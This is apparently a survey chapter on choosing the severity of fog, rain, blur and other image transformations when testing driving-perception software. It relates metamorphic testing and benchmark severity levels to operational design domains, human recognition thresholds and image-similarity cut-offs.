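# Setting the severity of image transformations by a driving system's operational design domain

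## Perception tests, severity and the operational design domain

Perception software in an automated driving system turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, including the course of the lane and the position of any person in it. Developers test this software largely on recorded images. No collection of recordings covers all the weather and light that a vehicle will meet, so testers also alter existing images. They add fog or rain, change the brightness, or blur or rotate the picture, and check that the software's output stays acceptable.

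The tester has to choose the strength of each image transformation. Testers learn little from haze too faint to change any detector's output, or from fog so thick that any system relying on an ordinary camera would fail, even a very good one. They can base the choice on the operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions in which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. Manufacturers can state many of these conditions in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour, and with some work a tester can convert these values into settings for an image transformation.

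### Tests without a known answer

Ordinary software testing assumes that the tester can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. A test oracle is whatever makes this possible, such as a table of known results or a human judge. Much software has no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily check that the path consists of real connections, but confirming that no shorter path exists is hard in any network of realistic size. They proposed running the program again with the start and end swapped. If every connection works in both directions, both runs must give the same distance. Different distances prove an error, even though the tester still does not know the correct distance.

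A metamorphic relation links the two runs. It specifies how the outputs for two inputs should be related, and a tester can check it without knowing the correct output for either. *HOMRS* (2021) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Because sin(x + π) = −sin(x), the tester can check that the program's answers for x and x + π differ only in sign. In the procedure described in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), the tester starts with a source test case, which may come from an existing test set, and uses the relation to build a follow-up test case from it. The tester then runs the program on both and takes any violation of the relation as proof of a fault.

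For perception software, the oracle is usually a person who draws a box around each object in an image and names it. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for testing traffic light detectors, describes this labelling as labour-intensive and says that it is sometimes impossible to collect images under sufficiently diverse conditions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists this problem as a major bottleneck. A metamorphic relation is one way to avoid it. For example, a tester can add light fog to a photograph of a pedestrian. The photograph is the source image and the foggy version is the follow-up image. The relation is that the detector should find the same pedestrian in both. Nobody has to label the follow-up image, because the fog does not change where the pedestrian is.

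"The same" needs some tolerance, because a detected box may shift by a few pixels without harm. Lu and colleagues, whose source images were labeled, used mean average precision, a standard score that credits a detected box only if it overlaps sufficiently with the true one. They averaged it over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%. The score of the four detectors they tried fell by 39.8% on the altered test images. A relation can also require the output to change. When Lu and colleagues turned a red light green in the image, they expected the detector to report a green light.

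This kind of relation checks only consistency. A detector that misses the same pedestrian in both the clear image and the foggy one satisfies it. To find missed pedestrians, testers therefore have to start from labelled images, or from images in which they know the detector succeeded.

### Severity

The severity of a transformation is the value of the parameter that sets how strongly it alters an image, such as the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur filter in pixels. For fog, testers use quite different scales. Lu and colleagues set the fog control of a general image-processing library to 2, which is a step on the library's own scale, not a distance. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) grades fog by visibility, the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of the contrast it has in clear air. Its dataset holds 666 scenes from a driving simulator, each in a clear version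 and three foggy versions with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

A scale in metres makes it possible to follow a single image through increasing severity. Suppose a pedestrian stands 60 m ahead of the camera on a clear day. Fog mixes the light from the pedestrian with a uniform grey, and in the model that Panwar and colleagues use, the remaining contrast falls exponentially with distance. The pedestrian keeps about 34% of the original contrast at 165 m visibility, about 17% at 100 m, under 3% at 50 m and about 0.01% at 20 m. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so at 20 m visibility even a black coat against a white background would differ from the fog by a small fraction of one level. No detector can recover the pedestrian from such an image, so the relation fails regardless of the quality of the software.

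Image transformations differ from the sine function in this respect. The sine relation holds for every x, so any violation is a fault, whereas the fog relation holds only up to some severity. A tester who does not know that limit cannot tell whether a violation means that the detector is faulty or that no detector could have passed the test.

The point at which perception fails also depends on the camera. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, placed pedestrian mannequins in a 30 m long fog chamber and compared a standard camera with a gated camera, which emits laser pulses and records only the light that returns from a chosen range of distances. At a visibility of 30–40 m, the standard camera showed only retroreflective objects, such as a construction sign, while the gated camera still showed the mannequins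 at the far end. When an oncoming car had its high beams on, the scattered light hid anything in front of the car or close to it from the standard camera, even in thinner fog with a visibility of 50–60 m. Fog also weakens laser light, so gated cameras fail too, but at a higher fog density. No single fog density could therefore serve as the limit for every system and scene.

The accuracy curve alone may not show a tester where poor performance ceases to be the detector's fault. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) tested six object detectors on 7,480 street images with synthetic rain of up to 200 mm/h and synthetic fog with visibility down to 30 m. The effect of fog on detection was roughly linear, and that of rain was more erratic. At least for fog, then, there was no sudden collapse in accuracy to mark a limit, and the tester has to take one from somewhere else.

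### What an ODD declaration contains

The ODD could serve as that limit because it comes from the system's design, not from the image or the test result. The full definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still uses this definition almost word for word.

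*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out what a declaration should contain. BSI, the British national standards body, published it as PAS 1883:2020, a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and less formal than a full standard. The taxonomy sorts the conditions into three top-level groups.

Scenery covers everything that does not move: the type of road, the number and width of lanes, the surface, signs, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary features such as roadworks. Entries are often yes or no. One sample declaration allows motorways, excludes minor roads, and requires at least two lanes with a minimum width of 3.7 m.

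Environmental conditions comprise weather, particulates (fog, dust, smoke), illumination and the vehicle's data connections. Image tests draw mostly on this group, and many of its conditions are measured in physical units. Developers give wind speed in metres per second and rainfall in millimetres per hour, and they must also state the time interval and area over which they averaged the rainfall. For fog, Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range (MOR), a distance in metres that shrinks as the air becomes less transparent. Daytime means ambient light above 2,000 lux, and night means less than 1 lux.

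Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself, whose speed is an attribute of the ODD because it often determines whether the other conditions are tolerable. Khastgir gives the example of a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A simple checklist cannot express this dependency, so the document also includes sample declarations written as sentences, one of which rules out motorways whenever it rains.

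The samples also show that declarations can be imprecise. One, for an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, allows rainfall "up to 10 mm/h" without specifying an interval or an area, although Khastgir's own requirements call for both.

BSI withdrew PAS 1883:2020, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS). Specification* (2020), on 25 March 2025, according to its catalogue entry. The taxonomy now in use is ISO 34503:2023, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in August 2023 and lists as published (ISO, 2023). The international standard builds on the British document and keeps scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements as its main divisions, so the change matters less than it may seem. It also adds rules for the format of an ODD declaration, including a clause on objective boundaries.

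BSI has rewritten PAS 1883 as a companion to the international standard. The new edition, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), is free to download, and a reseller's revision history dates it to 13 March 2025. It adds attributes for vehicle type and vulnerable road users, according to BSI's shop page. According to the draft scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, it also gives detailed examples of how to describe rainfall and wind in space and time, which is the information missing from the Olympic Park declaration.

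Under the international standard, testers can use the ODD definition to decide whether a scenario lies inside the domain, outside it or at its boundary (ISO, 2023). The same idea applies to a transformed image. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) limits its metamorphic relation to pairs in which both the source and the follow-up input satisfy every ODD constraint. Lu and colleagues set no such condition. Their relation requires the output to stay the same however a tester adds weather or camera effects, so as written, a missed traffic light would count against the detector in fog of any density.

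### An invented motorway function

A hypothetical system, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the difference easier to see. Its ODD covers driving on motorways at speeds up to 80 km/h, in daylight, with rain up to 10 mm/h and an MOR of at least 150 m. Like the limit for the Olympic Park, the rainfall limit lacks an averaging interval and an area, which a real developer would have to supply. Pedestrians may not use motorways, as Khastgir notes, but people do climb out of broken-down cars, so the system still has to detect them.

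Some published test series use physical units, so their settings can be sorted by these limits. The comparison below treats visibility in each series as equal to MOR and uses the rainfall figures as reported.

| Test series | Inside the invented ODD | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Panwar and colleagues, fog (visibility) | 165 m | 100, 50 m |
| *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, fog (visibility) | 750, 375, 150 m | 75, 50, 40, 30 m |
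| *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, rain | 1, 5 mm/h | 17, 25, 50, 100, 200 mm/h |

Five of the fourteen weather settings in the 2019 experiments lie inside the invented ODD, including fog at 150 m, which is exactly at the limit. An average over all fourteen would mostly describe conditions in which this function is not meant to drive. The source image also matters, because half of the scenes that Panwar and colleagues generated are set at night, and even the clear versions of those scenes are outside the ODD of a daylight function.

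If the function's detector misses a pedestrian at 375 m visibility, the failure counts against the detector. At 50 m visibility, the vehicle should no longer be driving itself. Another part of the system, or a person, should have recognised that conditions had left the ODD, and either a driver should have taken over or the vehicle should have reached a minimal risk condition (a stable stop). ISO also calls for tests outside the ODD, but their purpose is to guard against use of the system in situations it was not designed for.

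Many transformations cannot go in the table. Lu and colleagues give no visibility for their level 2 fog, and their motion blur, which uses a filter 15 pixels wide, cannot be converted to a speed without the camera's exposure time and field of view. Even the entries in metres depend on a convenient assumption about what visibility means. The remaining question is which severities a test of the invented motorway function may use if a failure is to count against the system.

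## Severity ranges set by convention

In most published image tests, researchers set severity ranges by convention. They choose round numbers that look plausible, copy the scale of an earlier benchmark, or strengthen a transformation until the picture looks too bad to use. None of this requires a vehicle or an ODD, which suits researchers testing a neural network on its own.

### DeepTest's ranges

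An early example is DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built to test networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. They ran it on Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo, three high-ranking entries in a public Udacity competition. Most of the variety in the test images came from seven simple transformations, each with about ten settings.

| Transformation | Parameter | Settings |
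|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle | 3° to 30° in steps of 3° |
| Translation | shift along both axes | 10 to 100 pixels in steps of 10 |
| Scale | enlargement factor | 1.5 to 6 in steps of 0.5 |
| Horizontal shear | shear factor | −1.0 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Contrast | gain (multiplies each pixel value) | 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2 |
| Brightness | bias (added to each pixel value) | 10 to 100 in steps of 10 |
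| Blur | filter width | 3 to 7 pixels, plus one filter of 9 pixels |

The parameter values are evenly spaced and start and end at round numbers. Tian and colleagues call the transformations realistic, but they tie none of the values to a particular camera, road or kind of weather. Some of the top settings are extreme. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a gain of 3 raises every pixel value of 85 or more to the maximum. A scale factor of 6 leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene in the picture if the picture stays the same size. A camera fixed to a car will hardly ever tilt by 30° relative to the road. But most of the blur filters are less than half as wide as the 15-pixel motion blur that Lu and colleagues used eight years later. Tian and colleagues made fog and rain by stacking Adobe Photoshop filters, and their list of parameters has no entry for either.

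A car can safely steer a little differently on the follow-up image, so a relation that demanded the identical angle would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore required only that

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human-labelled steering angle for source image i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the follow-up image. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error over the original images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester sets.

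This formula needs a human label for every source image, so it loses the main advantage of a metamorphic relation. It also tolerates larger errors from a less accurate network. Epoch had a mean squared error of 0.10 on the original images and Rambo 0.05, so Epoch is allowed twice the squared error. The networks express the angle as a fraction of the 25° maximum. If the published errors are on that scale, λ = 5 allows Rambo to err by 12.5° and Epoch by almost 18° before the formula counts a violation.

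### False positives and the filter

Tian and colleagues knew that the upper ends of their ranges were a problem. After a rotation of 30°, they note, it is hard to define the correct steering angle without knowing what the image shows. They dealt with this by adding a filter. They counted errors at a given setting only if the network's mean squared error at that setting stayed within a margin ε of its error on the original images:

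|MSE(transformation, setting) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, they counted 6,339 errors.

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Rotation | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Scale | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shear | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | 0 | 56 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
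| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

The last row comes from a search that combined transformations and kept the images that activated additional neurons in the network. (The running text of the paper swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree on the figures above.)

The low counts are hard to interpret because the filter selects severities using the tested network's own average error. If a network misjudged every image rotated by 12°, its average error at that angle would be high, so the filter would exclude the setting and the count would include no rotation errors there. Chauffeur and Rambo have no counted rotation errors at any angle. They may have handled rotation well, or so badly that the filter excluded their errors.

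Rain and fog did not go through the filter because neither was assumed to change the correct steering angle. That assumption holds for fog only up to some density. Nearly two thirds of the errors come from one network, Rambo, in fog of unstated density, and the results cannot show whether a good network would have done better.

The totals also depend heavily on the two thresholds. With ε fixed at 0.03, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduces the count for the seven simple transformations from 23,391 to 3, but the count for fog only from 9,018 to 2,801.

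Tian and colleagues manually checked the reported errors and judged 130 of them to be false positives, in which the network's steering was in fact safe. The false positive rate was about 2% overall and 8% for the simple transformations. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. The check covered only the steering, so an unsafe angle in fog too thick to see through would still have counted as a genuine error.

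### Numbered levels

Another convention comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies fifteen kinds of image damage, each at five predefined levels, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). Each level is an index into a short list of settings in the benchmark's code. The settings may be filter widths for blur, variances for noise, and quality factors for compression.

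Driving benchmarks adopted both the kinds of damage and the severity levels. As Becker and colleagues recount, Michaelis and colleagues applied every kind of damage in the set, at every level, to every image in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Öksüz and colleagues later applied an extended set to BDD100K, another driving collection, but gave each image only one kind of damage at one level. The severity scale came from a test of photograph classifiers, which had no ODD.

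*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adapts the same framework to video from a forward-facing car camera. It starts from 10 clean clips of about four seconds each, recorded in Michigan, and applies 12 corruptions to each clip at five levels, producing 600 corrupted clips. The five levels are normalised severities of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. Aher describes the lowest as barely perceptible and the highest as a substantial loss of visibility or sensor readability.

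Each clip's metadata records the settings behind it, and some of these could be translated into physical terms. Exposure changes, for instance, are in photographic stops, each of which doubles or halves the light. For fog, Aher's example of a stored setting is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself, which does not determine how far a camera can see.

Aher also gives every clip a "Global Sensor Health Index" between 0 and 1 and reports that it falls steadily with severity for all 12 corruptions. This follows from the formula, which computes the index from the severity and a weight for each corruption. A baseline network that estimated the index from the video frames alone achieved a correlation of only 0.34. Its estimates barely changed between level 1 and level 5 for sensor noise, JPEG compression and defocus blur. The network may be poor at recognising these corruptions, as Aher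 concludes, but the levels may also look more alike than one would expect from their numbers.

Only one of the ten source clips shows a freeway, so 540 of the 600 corrupted clips are outside the invented motorway function's ODD, regardless of severity.

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses three severity levels instead of five to test a method for repairing the top-down map that a driving system builds from six cameras. Its fog has a density of 0.3, 1.2 or 1.5, and its brightness transformation multiplies pixel values by 1.3, 1.8 or 2.2. The paper gives no unit for the fog density, although density would normally have one in the physical model of light scattering that it uses. If the unit is per metre, a density of 1.5 means a visibility of about 2 m, and no camera network could pass the test. If it is per kilometre, the visibility is about 2 km, and the fog would matter little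 at ordinary braking distances. The density might also multiply a distance that the software has rescaled, in which case the visibility can't be calculated from it.

DeepTest brightens an image by adding a constant to every pixel, whereas RESBev multiplies every pixel by a factor. At the top settings, a mid-grey pixel of 100 becomes 200 in DeepTest and 220 in RESBev, which is fairly similar. But a dark pixel of 20, perhaps part of a coat at dusk, becomes 120 in DeepTest and 44 in RESBev. The highest brightness levels in the two papers therefore produce quite different images.

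The levels are also unevenly spaced. For darkening, the three factors are 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so an average over them counts almost the same condition twice. Zhuo and colleagues say they chose the levels to avoid excessive drops in performance, but the drops were still large. In fog, one existing network's score fell from 33.0 to an average of 9.9 across the levels. Choosing levels this way, as with DeepTest's filter, bases severity on how well networks perform, but a requirement for a vehicle has to come from outside the network.

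### Levels set by eye

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared a much larger set of transformations. They collected 38 types from the literature and kept 32. The types they dropped include rotation, shear and mirror reflection, which they considered likely to produce invalid driving images. Their example for rotation is an angle of 180°, which turns the scene upside down. This is an objection to high severity, but dropping rotation also excluded the small rotations that a slightly misaligned camera could produce.

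Lambertenghi and colleagues set the levels by strengthening each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the last understandable setting as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. This is quicker than measuring a human-tolerated range, within which visible changes do not measurably worsen people's recognition, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement.

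They then tested one component, a segmentation network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, and a complete driving function that kept a simulated car in its lane and controlled its speed. On unaltered images, the network scored 0.66 for overlap with the correct areas, and the driving function completed all ten test roads in both the Udacity and the Donkey Car simulators. The figures below are averages over the five levels, with 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator.

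| Perturbation | Segmentation score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (stray bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two regions of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Phase scrambling | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
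| Translation | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

A perturbation's effect on segmentation was a poor guide to its effect on driving. Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for segmentation but caused almost no failed drives. Contrast left the segmentation score unchanged, yet the car completed only about half its drives in one simulator. Some disagreement is expected, because segmentation and driving are different tasks done by different networks. Results also differed between the two simulators, most strikingly for snow. According to the abstract, every category of perturbation exposed problems, but not every individual perturbation did, and zigzag lines caused no failed drives in either simulator.

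Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that many of the 32 perturbations do not depict natural conditions. Some of the most damaging perturbations are among these. Weather does not, for example, swap an image's colour channels or blend one part of the image into another. An ODD has no attribute for such effects, so a tester cannot place them inside or outside the domain at any severity. Some of them could represent a camera fault, but that would require a separate argument about how often such faults occur and what the vehicle should do about them.

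Unnatural perturbations can still be useful in training. After Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the segmentation network further on perturbed images, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in simulated fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. In the Udacity simulator, the share of drives completed in fog rose from 14% to 57%. Scores in clear conditions also improved, so part of the gain may come from the additional scenes rather than the perturbations.

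### Comparing a level with an ODD

A tester cannot look up whether "fog, level 3" lies inside an ODD that gives its fog limit in metres. The level number also does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in the image. Becker and colleagues found this when they measured 59 image degradations from three existing collections on 5,000 photographs. One of their measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 meaning no difference.

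Two of the collections contain a transformation called "Gaussian blur". ImageNet-C's five levels run from 0.17 to 0.54 on this measure. In the other collection, level 1 leaves the image unchanged and level 3 reaches 0.16, about as strong as level 1 in ImageNet-C. Fog levels also differ, with ImageNet-C's strongest fog measuring 0.40, between levels 2 and 3 of the fog in a collection of camera faults. Even within one collection, a higher level can be weaker. In ImageNet-C's extended set, level 3 of the colour saturation change alters the image less than level 1.

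Becker and colleagues propose publishing such measurements alongside the levels and sorting each degradation by its cause (the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing or the data transfer) and by its visible effect. This would make benchmarks easier to compare but would not connect them to an ODD, because an LPIPS value of 0.4 can come from fog, blur or noise, and the same fog changes a photograph of a distant skyline more than one of a nearby wall. The researchers call their measurements descriptive and note that driving research already has fog models that use distance and visibility.

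Suppose the invented motorway function's pedestrian detector passes at DRIVE-C's first two fog levels and fails from level 3 upwards. The benchmark result is the same whether level 3 corresponds to a visibility of 300 m, which is inside the function's ODD, or 60 m, which is outside it.

### Ranking without units

Levels without units still allow comparisons between models. If two detectors receive identical altered images and one finds more pedestrians at level 3, it is the better detector at that level, whatever the level corresponds to in metres. A developer can also see whether a new version of the software performs better than the last.

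Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, built a ranking of this kind. They altered 100 images with seven effects, including fog, rain, snow and darkness, at intensities from 10% to 100% of the maximum their software library allows. For each image they recorded the lowest intensity at which a detector's output changed, and averaged the results. The average over the seven effects was 71.9% for Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, and about 43% for detectors from the YOLO family. Pettersen and Zhu criticise benchmarks with a few fixed levels because these do not show the intensity at which a detector fails. They raised the intensity step by step because it is unclear whether a detector that fails at one intensity also fails at every higher one.

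Even a ranking depends somewhat on the scale, at least when it is based on averages. Suppose detector A first fails at 50% on both of two images, and detector B at 20% on one and 90% on the other. B leads, with an average of 55% to A's 50%. If physical measurements showed that the library stretches the upper half of its scale, so that 90% should be 70%, B's average would drop to 45% and A would lead. The gap between 72% and 43% is probably too wide for a modest correction to reverse the ranking.

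For a particular vehicle, the relevant ranking of detectors is the one within its ODD. A detector that excels in very thick fog may have a better average over all intensities than another detector but miss more pedestrians in the light haze where the motorway function drives. Pettersen and Zhu also want their method to identify when a system should be restricted or disengaged. That would require a threshold that the vehicle can check on the road, but its sensors can't measure fog as a percentage of a software library's setting.

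## Severity limits based on human recognition and image similarity

A tester can also set the limit by measuring how much the follow-up image differs from its source, or by checking whether people still recognise what it shows. Neither method requires a rainfall figure or a visibility in metres and, unlike DeepTest's filter, neither depends on how well the network under test performs.

### People as the yardstick

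In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that because driving software does a job that people normally do, a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the system's either. Much earlier work on robustness considered only changes that people can hardly see. Frost or a large change in brightness alters an image far more, yet people still recognise the cars in it. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, missed the car in several such images.

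To turn this rule into a test, they needed a scale for visible change. A transformation's own parameter is a poor one, because the same increase in brightness can hide objects in a bright picture and reveal them in a dark one. They based their scale, called visual change or Δv, on an established image-quality score, visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the altered image and divides it by the amount the viewer could extract from the original. The score is 1 for an unchanged image, approaches 0 as the picture becomes unreadable, and exceeds 1 if the change makes the picture clearer. Visual change is then

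Δv = 0, if people cannot see the change or if VIF > 1

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

The human-tolerated range for a transformation runs from Δv = 0 to a threshold that has to be found by experiment. Hu and colleagues define two requirements on this range, each with its own threshold.

Correctness-preservation requires the system to be at least as accurate over all altered images with Δv ≤ t_c as it is on the original images. Checking this requires labelled images.

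Prediction-preservation compares the system's answers on an original image and its transformed version, so it is a metamorphic relation and needs no labels. Even a tiny change flips a few answers, so requiring perfect agreement would be unreasonable. The system must keep its answers across all pairs with Δv ≤ t_p at least as often as it does across the least-altered pairs.

A system with low accuracy can satisfy the first requirement. In an example with three photographs and six brightened versions of them, ResNet50 classifies a third of the originals and a third of the brightened images correctly, so it passes. It fails prediction-preservation because it gives the same answer as for the original on all three of the mildest changes, but on only five of the six brightened images overall.

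### The recognition experiment

To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each image for 200 ms and chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern between images limited further processing in the brain. The researchers tested eight transformations, using 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

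The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, grouped them into intervals and smoothed the results. They used a one-sided binomial test with a cut-off of 0.05 to find the Δv at which people's performance dropped significantly. They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images 32 pixels wide.

| Transformation | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
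|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| RGB (colour channels) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(The running text of the paper gives slightly different ImageNet thresholds for brightness, 0.8 and 0.86.)

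People could still tell cars from other things in photographs so blurred that only about 2% of the visual information was left, as estimated using VIF. With colour jitter, their performance dropped at about half as much visual change. The same Δv can therefore be harder for people under one transformation than under another, so each transformation needs its own threshold.

The thresholds also depend somewhat on the size of the experiment. A test with more participants can detect a smaller drop in performance, so the human-tolerated range would tend to end at a lower Δv. "People are not affected" here means that about 5,000 answers per transformation did not reveal an effect.

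### Thirteen classifiers against the human rule

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a classifier can fail even when its accuracy falls only slightly. On ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a gap of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. A classifier passes only if the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With that standard deviation, it would have to be about one percentage point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible when its accuracy on the originals is already 99.53%.

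Within the human-tolerated range, the ImageNet classifiers were at most about half a percentage point less accurate than on the original images. Some even kept their answers slightly more often over the whole range than for the least-altered pairs. The CIFAR-10 classifiers did worse, and one fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes. All of these figures come from a choice between two answers, which is much easier than locating every vehicle and pedestrian in a street scene.

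For Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, ImageNet-C's five severity levels cover less than the range that people tolerated in the experiment, and for brightness they extend beyond it. A developer who tests only at those levels will miss some failures on images that people can still recognize, and will count some failures on images that people also struggle to recognize.

### The full range of visual change

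Two years later, largely the same group dropped the single threshold and measured performance over the whole scale from Δv = 0 to Δv = 1. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 corruptions with 7,718 participants. The images again appeared for 200 ms, but participants now chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals.

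For each corruption, they plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for each of 21 networks, and measured robustness as the area under each curve. This gives every degree of visual change equal weight, regardless of how many test images fall there. ImageNet-C's images are spread much less evenly. Its motion blur covers only a third of the Δv scale and its Gaussian blur 56%, compared with 97% for both in the new test sets.

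People's accuracy declined slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point that differed between corruptions. No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, however, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded about 0.85. A tester who stops at the end of the human-tolerated range may therefore overlook conditions that good software can handle.

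Shen and colleagues also found a way to reduce the number of human experiments. Four kinds of noise had statistically indistinguishable effects on people, as did five kinds of blur, so a tester could use results from one kind for the others in its group. Motion blur, the kind that matters most for a moving camera, was not in the blur group and needs its own data. The kinds of noise did differ in their effects on networks.

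VIF cannot score geometric changes, so the method only covers changes in pixel values, and DeepTest's rotations, translations and shears have no Δv. Neither experiment included fog or rain, the two weather conditions that the invented motorway function limits, and the closest transformation tested was frost.

### Similarity cut-offs

A simpler method needs no participants. The tester computes how similar the follow-up image is to its source and discards it if the score falls below a fixed value. Two common scores are the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares edges, textures and patterns, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared difference between pixels:

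PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, for example, allows a root-mean-square difference of up to 25.5 in pixel value. Only the lowest two of DeepTest's ten brightness settings would pass, unless many pixels were already close to white.

Such a PSNR floor can reject conditions that belong in the test. At the motorway function's fog limit, an MOR of 150 m, an object 50 m away keeps about 37% of its contrast with the fog. If the road surface there has a pixel value of 60 and the fog a value of 200, the fog raises the surface's value to about 148. A change of this size in just a tenth of the picture reduces the PSNR to about 19 dB. The tester would discard the image, although the vehicle is designed to drive in this fog.

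An image can also pass the same floor after losing the object the test is about. Suppose a pedestrian fills 40 by 100 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image, and a faulty transformation paints background over her, changing each of those pixels by 100. The PSNR is still about 35 dB, far above the floor, because the other 99.8% of the image is unchanged. SSIM averaged over the whole image has a similar weakness, and so does VIF.

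The tester can also restrict the transformation's parameters beforehand instead of checking the finished image. Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) do this in *DiverGet*, a tool that searches for satellite and aerial images on which a compressed network disagrees with its full-precision original. They consider it impossible to define all the valid neighbours of an image, so they constrain the parameters to favour valid results. This takes little computation and also works for geometric changes, but someone still has to set the limits of the permitted range.

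### Learned validity checks

A trained model can also decide whether a transformed image is still valid. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. The input does not have to look realistic. For an animal classifier, a heavily edited image of a dog is valid if people still recognise it as a dog.

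They compared human judgement with two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The tester trains the autoencoder on the same images as the system under test, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. DAIV sets this threshold using a second collection of unsuitable images, while SelfOracle, designed for driving systems, sets it from a chosen false alarm rate.

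Riccio and Tonella had 220 people assess images from five test generators, two people per image, and set aside the images on which the two disagreed. The validators agreed with the people 78% of the time on average, but failed seriously in some cases.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image. The two assessors agreed on only ten of the 20 images from one generator, and they rejected four of those ten. The validators had learned so many small details from this varied dataset that they could reconstruct even incoherent patchworks.

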